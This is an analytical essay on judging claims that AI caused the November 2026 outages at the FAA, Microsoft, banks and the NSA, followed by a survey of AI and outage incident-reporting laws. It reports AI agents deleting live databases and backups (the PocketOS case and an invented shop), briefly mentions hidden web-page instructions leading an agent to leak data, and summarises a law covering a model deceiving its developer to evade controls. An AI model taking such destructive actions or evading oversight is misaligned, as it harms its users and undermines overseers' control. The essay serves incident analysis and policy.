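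Amazon should already have most of the material. In its February post about Kiro, Amazon explained that its Correction of Error process reviews incidents whatever their effect on customers. With the blanks filled in from that review, and if the records support it, the March statement could have read:

> Between [date] and [date], [number] separate faults interrupted our shopping site. In one of them, on [date], an engineer asked [tool and maker] how to [task]. The tool relied on an outdated wiki page and gave wrong advice, which the engineer followed. Because we had no [safeguard], the change affected [number] orders over [hours]. With correct advice, this outage would probably not have happened. We have corrected the page and added [safeguard]. For the other outages, we checked [records] and asked the engineers who made the changes, and found no AI-written code. We cannot rule out code pasted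 from a chat assistant.

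## Judging someone else's account of an outage

Few companies publish anything as complete as that sample statement. Outsiders usually have to judge an outage from a few sentences by people with something at stake. In November 2026, Americans had many such statements to judge at once. Microsoft 365, which includes email and office software, failed on 12 November, and the FAA halted flights the next day. Within a week, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), Chase customers had trouble reaching their money, Apple's iCloud and payment services went down, and the NSA lost its classified network. Some officials and headline writers blamed AI, while others ruled it out.

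### The FAA's new AI tool

The ground stop, an order that keeps planes at their airports, began at about 3:54 p.m. on Friday 13 November and lasted more than four hours. The FAA had recently introduced SMART, an AI system that gives air traffic controllers recommendations, and people quickly suspected it.

*FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports two denials from that evening. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, said investigators had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of interference by AI, though they were still looking. Sean Duffy, the Transportation Secretary, went further and said, "There's no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened." His reason was that SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers where aircraft are.

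The suspicion rested on timing, which is weak evidence when an organisation is always changing something. The FAA was in the middle of a huge overhaul. Suppose that it and its contractors made ten changes a month that were big enough to attract attention (an invented figure). Any three-day period would then contain one such change on average, and the chance of at least one would be

1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

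Even if a failure had nothing to do with any recent change, a reporter looking back over the previous three days would find a change to suspect about 63% of the time. Finding one should therefore raise the odds that a recent change was responsible by a factor of only about 1.6 (1 divided by 0.63), and that increase has to be divided among all the changes made in those three days.

People also tend to suspect whatever they already fear. When an outage in a system that warns pilots of hazards grounded US flights in 2023, many people feared a cyberattack. The FAA later found that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

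Duffy's denial was better than a bare one because he gave a reason that someone could check, but the reason did not fit the failure very well. The failure was in the network that carries radar data and radio traffic between sites, and a program could in principle have overloaded it without being connected to STARS or ERAM. To rule SMART out, he would have needed to say whether it used that network and how much traffic it sent. He also made the strong claim of "no possible way" before anyone had found the cause. He seems to have been right, but listeners that evening had little reason to be as sure as he was.

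### Eighteen days of explanations

The official explanation changed repeatedly over the next eighteen days. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, collected most of the versions. King (2026), in *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop*, and MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) supply the others:

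| Date | Who | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Duffy and other officials | Ageing switches and routers became overloaded, while new digital equipment kept working |
| 14 November | Duffy | Either "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment" |
| 15 November | FAA | A flood of connection attempts, traced to sites in Texas and Arkansas; root cause still under investigation |
| 16 November | King | Someone had misconfigured new equipment, which overwhelmed older systems |
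| Later in November | The router's maker, Juniper | The router worked as the installer had configured it |
| 30 November | The network contractor, L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent switch from copper to fibre made this worse |
| 1 December | Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA | A technician forced an installation on a faulty fibre line |

Bedford told a House committee that the trouble began on 21 October, when an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a router at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician returned on 13 November, but a fault in the fibre line that he did not know about kept the router from configuring itself properly, and he forced the change through. This set off what Bedford called "a cascading event on a backup copper line". By the FAA's figures, the network received roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.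 Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights.

Bedford's account is much stronger than Duffy's denial because it connects one person's action to the harm through a sequence of events that doesn't involve SMART. A denial excludes one possible cause without identifying the actual one. Bedford also gave dates, a place and a fault in a particular line, all of which Congress or the contractor could check.

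The best evidence came from the repair. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked the El Dorado site and a second one in Amarillo, Texas, where another recently installed router had misbehaved. This resembles an experiment in which a suspected cause is removed, but it happened only once, and blocking both sites cannot show whether either alone would have brought the network down. The FAA acted on the same theory when it switched off the function behind the flood on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones. Scripps News reported the pause on 17 November in *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026).

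The account of the main events is also more credible because parties with reason to contradict each other agree on it. The FAA and L3Harris both describe a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network, and Juniper, in defending its router, disputes only whose fault the flood was. Each points to someone else's work. L3Harris wants new software from the router maker, Juniper points to the installer, and Bedford named the contractor's technician, although he also took "full responsibility" and promised closer supervision.

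These explanations can all be true at once, since a forced installation might have done no harm if the routers had been compatible. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) calls the finding a "preliminary root cause", which seems about right. A reader can be fairly confident that new routers started the flood, but much less confident about who should have prevented it.

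The first explanation had also been misleading in a way that suited the government. On 13 November, officials blamed ageing equipment and praised the new equipment, but the flood started at newly installed routers, although the old equipment could not cope with it. Days before the ground stop, the administration had asked for $30 billion to modernise air traffic control, and it raised the request to $50 billion afterwards, so it had a reason to emphasise the system's age.

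### Microsoft's latent defect

Microsoft ruled out AI while it was still restoring service. In a 13 November post, reproduced in Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage*, the company said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". It blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade with a fault that surfaced after a more recent change.

Two days later, a preliminary report to customers gave a more exact cause. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a defect in a July update to the gateway servers, which handle traffic to Microsoft 365. Under heavy load, parts of a Windows process had to wait for one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Microsoft's load tests missed this because they focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where the effect is milder.

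On 12 November, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, moved to the gateway that also carries email. The day before, an unrelated issue had taken nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity out of service. Each time a server stopped responding, its traffic went to the next one, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours, the share of unresponsive servers peaked at more than 80%.

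Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, still lists the defect and names three operating conditions: planned maintenance that reduced capacity, the shift of Teams traffic, and peak traffic in North America. "Planned maintenance" does not sound like "an unrelated issue". Either Microsoft corrected itself or two people summarised the same event differently. The difference matters a little because a company can schedule maintenance for a quieter day.

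Microsoft also claims that the three conditions together would have been harmless without the defect. Its engineers can test this by running the same load with and without the July code. Outsiders cannot, but the claim is at least specific enough to be proven wrong.

The executive summary opens with what the defect did and what triggered it. If the rest of the report also doesn't say whether a person or an AI tool wrote the July code, readers cannot conclude anything about it either way, because programmers have been producing this kind of fault for decades and a blameless review has no reason to name an author.

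But without that information, the denial of 13 November rules out less than it seems to. "Not related to AI / agents" most naturally means that no agent made a bad change and no attacker used AI. It could also mean that no AI tool wrote the faulty code, but Microsoft had not yet publicly traced the fault to the July update when it made the statement, so it may not have known which code to check. The "earlier" upgrade in the post could be the July update, and someone may already have looked up its history, but the post does not mention a check.

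Microsoft holds the update's commit history and any labels for AI-written code, which could show whether AI wrote any of the update. Knowing this would help determine whether the outage would have happened without AI. It would hardly change the repair, because the load tests need to cover the more powerful machines whoever writes the code.

### Banks, the NSA and hurried patches

Wall Street executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that hurried patches for security flaws found by AI had brought systems down. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Jeff Stein of The Washington Sun, and other outlets repeated his story. Stanciuc notes that The Next Web had not verified it independently.

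A spokesperson for Senator Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages. This may not be a second source, because Warner is the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee and his team may have learned this from the same conversations. It is safer to count the two reports as one source until someone shows that they are independent.

Better evidence arrived on 24 November. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed the recent banking glitches to real-time AI security patching. Moynihan spoke under his own name and runs one of the banks that had an outage, so he was in a position to know. But protecting customers is one of the more comfortable explanations a bank can give for an outage, and he gave it while assuring customers that their money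 was safe. "AI security patching" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI found the flaws, that AI wrote or installed the patches, or that the bank was preparing for attackers who use AI.

The claim has three links, and each one needs its own evidence:

| Link | NSA | Bank of America | JPMorgan Chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the flaw | Unnamed sources | Its chief executive, in general terms | Unnamed sources, about banks in general |
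| Staff patched that flaw | Reported, for flaws in PHP | Its chief executive, in general terms | Not confirmed |
| The patch caused the outage | Unnamed sources and Warner's spokesperson | Its chief executive, in general terms | The bank blames a software bug |

A claim that depends on a chain like this is less certain than any single link. Someone who is 80% sure of the first link, 80% sure of the second given the first, and 80% sure of the third given both should be only about 51% sure of the whole claim (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A bank could settle the question for its own outage by publishing which flaw it was patching, who had found it, and what the patch broke.

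The fact-checking site Crosscheck overstated the case against the unnamed sources. In the summary of *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), it wrote that official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA "contradict" them. This is fair for the FAA, where the trouble came from a router. But JPMorgan attributed its trouble to a software bug, which a bad patch can introduce, so its explanation is compatible with the sources' story. Hochstein found that the NSA was patching at the time, which supports part of that story. Crosscheck was more careful in its ratings, marking two of the three claims it checked unproven and one misleading.

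The large number of patches also made this explanation convincing. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc quotes. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote on X that some of the outages were "a consequence of a deluge of patches", but he did not link any specific patch to a specific outage.

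If patches were breaking large services everywhere, outages should also have become more common over the whole month. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) gives figures from Downdetector, a site where users report problems. The site received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But over the previous 30 days it recorded only three major outages, when five would be typical.

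Neither figure is strong evidence. If the true average is five outages a month, a month with three or fewer would occur by chance about 27% of the time, so outages had not clearly become rarer. The weekly record counts complaints, and a single failure at a service as large as Microsoft 365 can produce many. Downdetector would also have no data on the NSA's classified network.

### Why both headlines appeared

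People who wrote that AI had caused the outages and people who wrote that it had not were often talking about different things:

| Who | What they said about AI | Kind of involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Mullin, 13 November | No evidence of AI-related interference with flights | AI acting, or an attacker using it |
| Duffy, 13 November | SMART could not have affected the ground stop | One named tool |
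| Microsoft, 13 November | Outage not related to AI or agents | Probably an agent's action or an attack |
| Mullin, 16 November | AI that writes and changes code could be contributing | AI-written code |
| Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb | Nothing to do with "shipping code with AI" | AI-written code |
| The Washington Sun's sources | Rushed fixes for AI-found flaws overwhelmed systems | AI's findings prompted a change |
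| Moynihan, 24 November | AI security patching is behind the banking glitches | Probably the same |

Only Mullin's suggestion of 16 November and Fong-Jones's remark really conflict, and neither had published records to support their view. Fong-Jones was judging by the pattern. She recognised cascading failures, in which one overloaded part pushes its work onto the next, and called them "a decades-old phenomenon". That describes how the Microsoft and FAA outages spread, but it does not show who wrote the code that started the Microsoft one.

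Most of the other statements could be true at once. A bank may have had its outage because AI found a flaw, even if no agent touched the bank's systems, and someone who knew this could honestly write either headline.

The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, disagrees with the story below it, which describes organisations that overwhelmed their own systems with updates meant to stop future attacks by AI. "Admit" is also too strong for a private conversation known through three unnamed people. In this version, AI may not even have found the flaws being patched. If a bank hurries out a patch because it fears attackers with AI, the resulting outage stems from that fear, and the bank might have done the same if the attackers had never come.

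The body of an article can also overstate its evidence. Walker writes that most of the outages "have been attributed to software patching", but the explanations she lists are a software bug at Chase, an unspecified technology problem at United Airlines, a flood of network traffic at the FAA and a bug at Microsoft. Only the Microsoft bug is known to have come from an update, and that update was more than three months old.

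A reader can often clear up the confusion by replacing "AI caused it" with a sentence that includes the people involved, such as "an engineer installed a patch for a flaw that AI had found, and the patch took down the service". If an article lacks the information for such a sentence, its headline is probably overstated.

### How accurate reports of agent incidents are

The November stories came out quickly and under pressure. To see how reports about agents hold up after a proper check, the best evidence is the catalogue that Wang and colleagues assembled before running their replications. They used AI agents to compare each of 253 incident records with the most detailed source available, such as a company's postmortem, a security advisory or the victim's own account:

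| Result of the check | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 | 66% |
| Confirmed after a correction | 76 | 30% |
| Unconfirmed | 7 | 3% |
| Contradicted by the sources | 2 | 1% |

The corrections usually concerned a number, a date or the name of a model. So the typical report in this collection was right that an agent had done something harmful, but had roughly a three in ten chance of getting a detail wrong. In a dispute, a wrong model name may lead people to blame the wrong vendor.

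The 30% may include mistakes by the AI agents that searched the web to produce the records, so it is not quite an error rate for the press. A record was "confirmed" if it matched its best source, which was often written by someone with an interest in the outcome, so the underlying account could still be false. For the PocketOS deletion, that source is the founder's own post, so even a perfect match would not show that the agent encountered a credential mismatch.

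The collection also consists only of reports that an agent did harm, so it leaves out incidents where a company kept quiet about an agent's part or successfully denied it. Readers can get some idea from the check of how often the press wrongly blames an agent, but not of how often agents escape blame. The 1% doesn't apply to guesses made on the first evening either, like the one about SMART, because most of those never become a detailed report that anyone could check.

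### The deleted Swedish series

One of the two contradicted reports concerned *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show on the Swedish channel TV4. On 14 October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished episodes and that the agent had deleted the entire season. Örn (2026) repeated the claim the same day for the news site Omni, in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* ("TV4 postpones premiere"). The article's first sentence attributes the claim to Aftonbladet's sources, but the headline states the agent's role as fact.

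At that stage, TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and a delay until the next year, and said it did not know of any AI involvement. A few days later, its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that a backup had failed and that AI was not responsible (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4's investigation found that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. The raw footage had survived, so editors could put the series together again.

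TV4's account deserves more weight than Aftonbladet's earlier report. TV4 first admitted that it did not know, and it ruled out AI only after an investigation. It was not selling an AI tool, and blaming a rogue agent would have been at least as convenient as blaming a careless person. Nobody has explained how Aftonbladet's sources knew that an agent was on the server.

TV4 announced its conclusion without publishing any logs, and it may have relied partly on what the production company, Mastiff, told it. Reporters could ask which account deleted the files and whether a program also had access to it, because an audit log can show a person's name even when an agent gave the command.

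The loss became serious because the backup failed, regardless of who deleted the episodes. Aftonbladet's sources had said nobody could restore the project, which was true of the edited episodes but not of the footage. A production company that read only the first story might have banned agents from its servers and left its backups untested.

### Questions for a reader

These questions apply to any published account of an outage, whether it blames AI or clears it:

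- Which kind of AI involvement is the speaker asserting or denying: an agent's action, AI-written code, AI's advice, or a change that AI's findings prompted?
- Had anyone found the cause by the time the speaker ruled AI in or out?
- Does the speaker's reason apply to the part that failed?
- How many other changes took place at about the same time?
- Did the fault stop when someone removed the suspected cause?
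- On which facts do people with opposing interests agree?
- How many original sources are behind the coverage, and how could they have known?
- Which record would settle the question, and who holds it?

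## Reporting to governments: duties in force and proposals

Readers cannot make a company answer such questions, but governments sometimes can. Some reporting laws cover AI and apply mostly to disasters, while others cover outages, whatever the cause. An incident like the PocketOS deletion can easily fall outside both.

### What the AI laws require

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. The Act's definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to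 property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after it learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report.

The provider must then investigate. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it informs the authorities. This rule could be important in a dispute about an agent, because if a vendor rewrote the agent's system prompt after a deletion and kept no copy, nobody could rerun the same agent to see whether it would repeat the deletion.

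Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus did not change that date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that provisions the Omnibus did not change apply from that day. But in the amended text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the rules that define a high-risk system do not start until December 2027 at the earliest. The most natural reading is that Article 73 has applied since August 2026 but does not yet cover any systems. Even after the definition takes effect, most systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

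The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, its reports will go to the European Commission's AI Office, with exceptions that include systems for critical infrastructure. If coding agents counted as high-risk, a report about Claude Code would go to the AI Office, because Anthropic makes both the model and the agent. A report about Cursor running the same Anthropic model would go to a national authority, which would have to notify the Commission.

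Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines of two days for disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other harms.

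Developers who sign the Code also agree to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis. When the Code was still a draft, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not described how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on. Because Article 55 concerns the model, it could cover an agent that nobody classes as high-risk. In principle, Anthropic might have to report something Cursor did with Claude.

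California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most heavily trained ones. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours, and the report goes to whichever authority is appropriate. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of event that qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that define it), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
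- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

The last kind requires no actual harm, which is unusual. But an ordinary outage will fall far below the law's threshold for "catastrophic", which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

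New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version had its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version adopts California's definition. Developers will have 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

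### What the outage laws require

Outage laws have shorter deadlines and much lower thresholds. The two important EU laws are NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers finance. In the US, bank regulators adopted a notification rule in 2021, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted one for listed companies in 2023.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | First report due | What they must give about the cause |
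|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud providers and online marketplaces | Incidents that cause, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or damage to others | 24 hours after learning of it | Whether they suspect an attack; later, the likely root cause |
| DORA | Banks and other financial firms | Major incidents in their computer systems | 4 hours after classing it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | Malicious action, process failure, system failure, human error or external event |
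| US bank rule | Banks | Incidents that disrupt service to a material part of their customers | 36 hours after deciding that it qualifies | Nothing specific; the rule sets no form |
| SEC rule | Listed companies | Material cybersecurity incidents | Four business days after judging it material | Nothing specific; the nature, scope, timing and impact of the incident |

None of these rules includes a question about AI, although an EU country could add one to its own NIS2 form. A European bank whose agent deleted a live database would have to classify the agent's role under DORA's five causes. The bank might list an overly broad credential as "human error" and a missing approval as "process failure". The agent's own decision could go under "system failure", which also covers broken disks. A regulator who later wanted to count incidents involving agents would have to read the free text, and would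 miss any incident where the bank hadn't mentioned the agent.

The AI Act could widen this gap. If a provider in certain high-risk fields already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If NIS2 counts as equivalent and an AI system shuts down part of a power grid, the grid operator might report the failure only under NIS2, without having to say whether AI was involved.

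The US also has a broader law for critical infrastructure, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline but leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define by regulation who must report and what. It covers events that harm systems "without lawful authority", which seems to exclude a company's own failed update. An agent's use of a valid credential for something nobody requested is harder to classify.

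In September 2026, CISA also joined the FBI and foreign agencies in publishing guidance on how service providers should communicate during outages, according to *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications* (Edwards, 2026). The guidance was not binding, so companies were free to ignore it during the outages two months later.

### Four incidents under these definitions

The table applies the definitions to three real disputes and to a typical bank outage of November 2026, assuming that AI found the flaw and the patch caused the failure. The last column uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which creates no legal duty.

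| Incident | AI Act: serious incident | California and New York: critical safety incident | Outage and data laws | OECD: AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS outage with Kiro | No; outside the EU, and no listed harm | No | Not under NIS2, because the affected service was in China | Doubtful; a cost tool is hardly critical infrastructure |
| Amazon's shopping site | Very unlikely; customers could shop again within hours | No | NIS2, if enough EU shoppers lost access | Arguable, for the outage that followed an AI tool's advice |
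| PocketOS | Unlikely; at most a report from Anthropic, if lost bookings were "serious harm to property" | No | Possibly EU data protection law | Yes, according to the OECD's incident monitor |
| Bank outage after a patch | No; the AI did not malfunction, and the outage ended | No | Yes, if it affected enough customers | Probably, if banking counts as critical infrastructure |

The EU's rules don't cover the AWS outage because it happened in China. If it had happened in Frankfurt, NIS2 would probably have applied, because a 2024 EU regulation requires cloud providers to report any service that is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. China has its own incident rules, which may or may not have covered a cost-management tool.

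For an online marketplace, the same regulation sets the threshold at 5% of its EU users or one million users, whichever is smaller. Amazon's six-hour outage would easily have qualified if it had affected its European sites in the same way. The outage falls well short of California's threshold because lost sales are not property damage, and even at an assumed $50 an order, the 6.3 million orders Amazon reportedly lost would come to about $315 million.

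PocketOS is small and its incident involved no attacker, so most outage laws would not apply to it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) might, because it counts the accidental loss of personal data as a breach, which a company normally has to report within 72 hours. If PocketOS held European drivers' bookings, it may have had to report the loss, but the report would have been about lost data and not about an agent.

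The bank is the clearest case, because US regulators' examples of a reportable incident include a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages for customers. The regulators may therefore have received prompt notice of several of the November outages. They might still not know how many followed patches for flaws that AI had found, because the rule did not require banks to report that.

The AI laws probably required no report on any of the four incidents. The outage laws would have led to reports, but those reports could have left out AI. Only the OECD's definition, which counts indirect harm from the mere use of AI, is broad enough to include a patch prompted by AI's findings.

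### Public databases of AI incidents

Volunteers and researchers collect some of the incidents that the laws leave out. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" implicating an AI system. The OECD's monitor gathers events from news reports and classifies them as incidents if they caused harm, or as hazards if they only could have. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that potentially cause harm. The same event involving an agent could therefore count as an incident in one database but not in another.

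The databases have the same weaknesses as their sources. The OECD monitor labels the PocketOS deletion an AI incident, with an AI-generated explanation that it harmed property and the communities that relied on the service. The entry also lists the company, a maker of car rental software, under "real estate" and reports that the agent deleted all the backups, although off-site copies survived. Counts of incidents by industry based on such entries would include these mistakes.

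The databases also lack most of the evidence needed to work out a cause. Ezell and colleagues note that because reporting is voluntary, entries rarely include sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning or browser history. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry.

Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Amazon's staff described a "trend" of incidents involving AI-assisted changes, which a database could record as one entry or a dozen. The choice would change any comparison with incidents that people caused.

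### What a report could contain

Sidhu and colleagues compare three proposed report forms. The European Commission's draft has open-ended questions, such as what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves the definite root cause to a later report. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria, including how an organisation was using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. The reporter also states whether AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can select more specific causes such as overreliance, misuse or human error. The third form, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, requires more technical documents and includes whether the harm is reversible.

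The OECD's distinction would help in a dispute like Amazon's. The company could have listed the AI tool's bad advice as a contributing factor while still arguing that its own missing safeguards mattered more.

Sidhu and colleagues also propose a form of their own, which a company can submit in stages. For each date and number, the reporter marks whether the answer is known, estimated or unknown. At the invented shop, the main entries in a first report might be:

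| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report type | Initial |
| Start date | Known: 14 October 2026, 09:12 UTC |
| End date | Unknown |
| What the system did | Listed the databases and deleted one named "orders-old" |
| System's role | Main contributing system |
| Deployment configuration | The agent could delete any database |
| Harm | Financial; amount unknown |
| Suspected contributing factors | Model issue, deployment context, user behaviour |

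The most useful instruction on the form is to describe what the system did without explaining why. The vendor and the engineer could both accept such a description, even though they disagreed about the cause. They would still disagree about the "main contributing system", since the vendor would call the credential the main problem. A first report might better record only that the agent took part, and leave the question of how much it contributed to the final report.

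Ezell and colleagues recommend including some of the agent's logs, documentation and tool details in the incident report and having developers and deployers keep the rest for investigators who request it. Their classification of causes can also show who should act. If hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into leaking data, the developer can filter the agent's inputs better and the organisation using the agent can block the page.

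All these forms depend on someone already suspecting AI. A smaller change might therefore achieve more. Regulators could add one question to every outage form, where the company would state what kind of AI involvement it had found, if any, or that it had not checked. On a second line, it would name the records behind its answer. Regulators would then learn about AI's part in outages that companies already have to report, without defining a new kind of incident. They would still miss incidents like PocketOS's, which are too small for the outage laws to cover.

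### Independent investigators

Even a good form contains only the company's account. In aviation, governments investigate crashes themselves rather than rely on the airline to find the cause. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board does this, separately from the FAA, which regulates airlines. Under international rules, the sole purpose of such an inquiry is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The airline and the manufacturer may lend technical experts, but the Board determines the probable cause and publishes it.

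An equivalent body could have settled much of the dispute about the AWS outage. It could have obtained Kiro's activity log and the history of the engineer's role, interviewed the engineer, and published its finding whether or not Amazon agreed. METR's researchers had much less independence when they studied the attack on Hugging Face, because they had to agree their questions with OpenAI.

The comparison with aviation is limited because crashes are rare and obvious, while Wang and colleagues found 199 agent incidents in less than two years from public reports alone. A board could investigate only a few, and it would need a rule for choosing them. A sensible rule might favour incidents where the parties disagree about the agent's role and other customers use the same agent, even if the damage was modest.

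The US set up a similar body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. It examined several major security failures but could not force companies to hand over evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. A board for AI incidents would need legal powers to obtain logs and enough protection from political interference to finish its inquiries.

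### Confidential reports of near misses

If the invented shop had given its agent a narrow credential, the command to delete "orders-old" would have failed, and nobody outside the shop would have heard about it. In aviation, pilots, controllers and others report such near misses to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

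Trout and colleagues want the US standards agency, NIST, to follow this approach and run a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents. They would also require disclosure of severe incidents, under a rule similar to the SEC's for cyber incidents. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses with AI.

Near misses could also supply the evidence missing from Amazon's claim that a person might have made the same mistake. A company could block deletions on live systems for everyone and record each attempt. If, to use invented figures, agents tried to delete a live environment in 12 of 400 repair jobs and engineers in 2 of 400 similar ones, the rates would be 3% and 0.5%. The company could then compare agents with engineers without losing any data. But people choose which near misses to report to a voluntary database, so it would give a poor estimate of such rates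 unless companies also submitted the total number of jobs.

### Advance notice of upgrades

After the outages of November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that companies tell customers about upgrades beforehand so that they can prepare, instead of communicating after a failure. The administration planned a call with companies to discuss this. "We're not pressuring the industry to do it," Mullin told the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). The main reason given for the proposal was public fear, which Mullin considered unfounded.

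This idea was raised for discussion, and no rule had been drafted. Dated notices could still help with attribution, because someone investigating an outage would have a list of recent changes written before anyone had a reason to hide or emphasise one of them. With so many changes going on, a change that coincided with the outage would still be only weak evidence of the cause.

Advance notices of major upgrades would not have explained much in November. The defect behind Microsoft's outage came with a July update and caused no visible harm for months. The FAA's trouble began with a router at a radio facility in Arkansas, which few people would have called a major upgrade. Bank customers might have benefited more from notices, since they could at least have withdrawn cash beforehand.

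Announcing an urgent patch also creates a security risk, because attackers learn that a flaw exists and that they still have time to exploit it. A bank could reduce this risk by announcing a maintenance window without naming the flaw. But when engineers install a patch within hours of learning about a flaw, they have hardly any time to warn anyone.

### Objections to wider reporting

Thresholds in these laws can be too vague to apply during an emergency. For example, it is unclear whether any software outage is "irreversible" if the service eventually returns. The AI Act required guidance on Article 73 by August 2025, but the European Commission still listed it as in preparation when it proposed the Omnibus later that year. Numerical limits, like the 30 minutes for cloud services, are much easier to use, but they tend to miss severe damage to a few customers, such as the rental companies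 that relied on PocketOS. A law could add a second test based on the harm to each customer.

Companies also object to the work of reporting. In the first hours after an incident, the engineers who could fill in the form are busy repairing the system, and a firm may owe similar reports to several authorities. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that a wider duty to report also burdens the authorities, especially if staff have to review each report by hand. They propose asking at first only for what a reporter can reasonably provide, linking later reports by an ID number, and making the reports machine-readable. These measures help more with the early paperwork than with the final analysis, which can take weeks. It seems reasonable to require a full analysis only for severe or disputed incidents.

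The best evidence about an agent is often commercially sensitive. Prompts, reasoning traces and scaffolding code can reveal how a product works, and logs may contain customers' data. Ezell and colleagues' proposal keeps most of this out of the initial report. California exempts reports under SB 53 from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. This protects secrets well, but outsiders cannot use the summary to check what a company said about a particular outage. An independent board could publish its finding on the cause without releasing the code.

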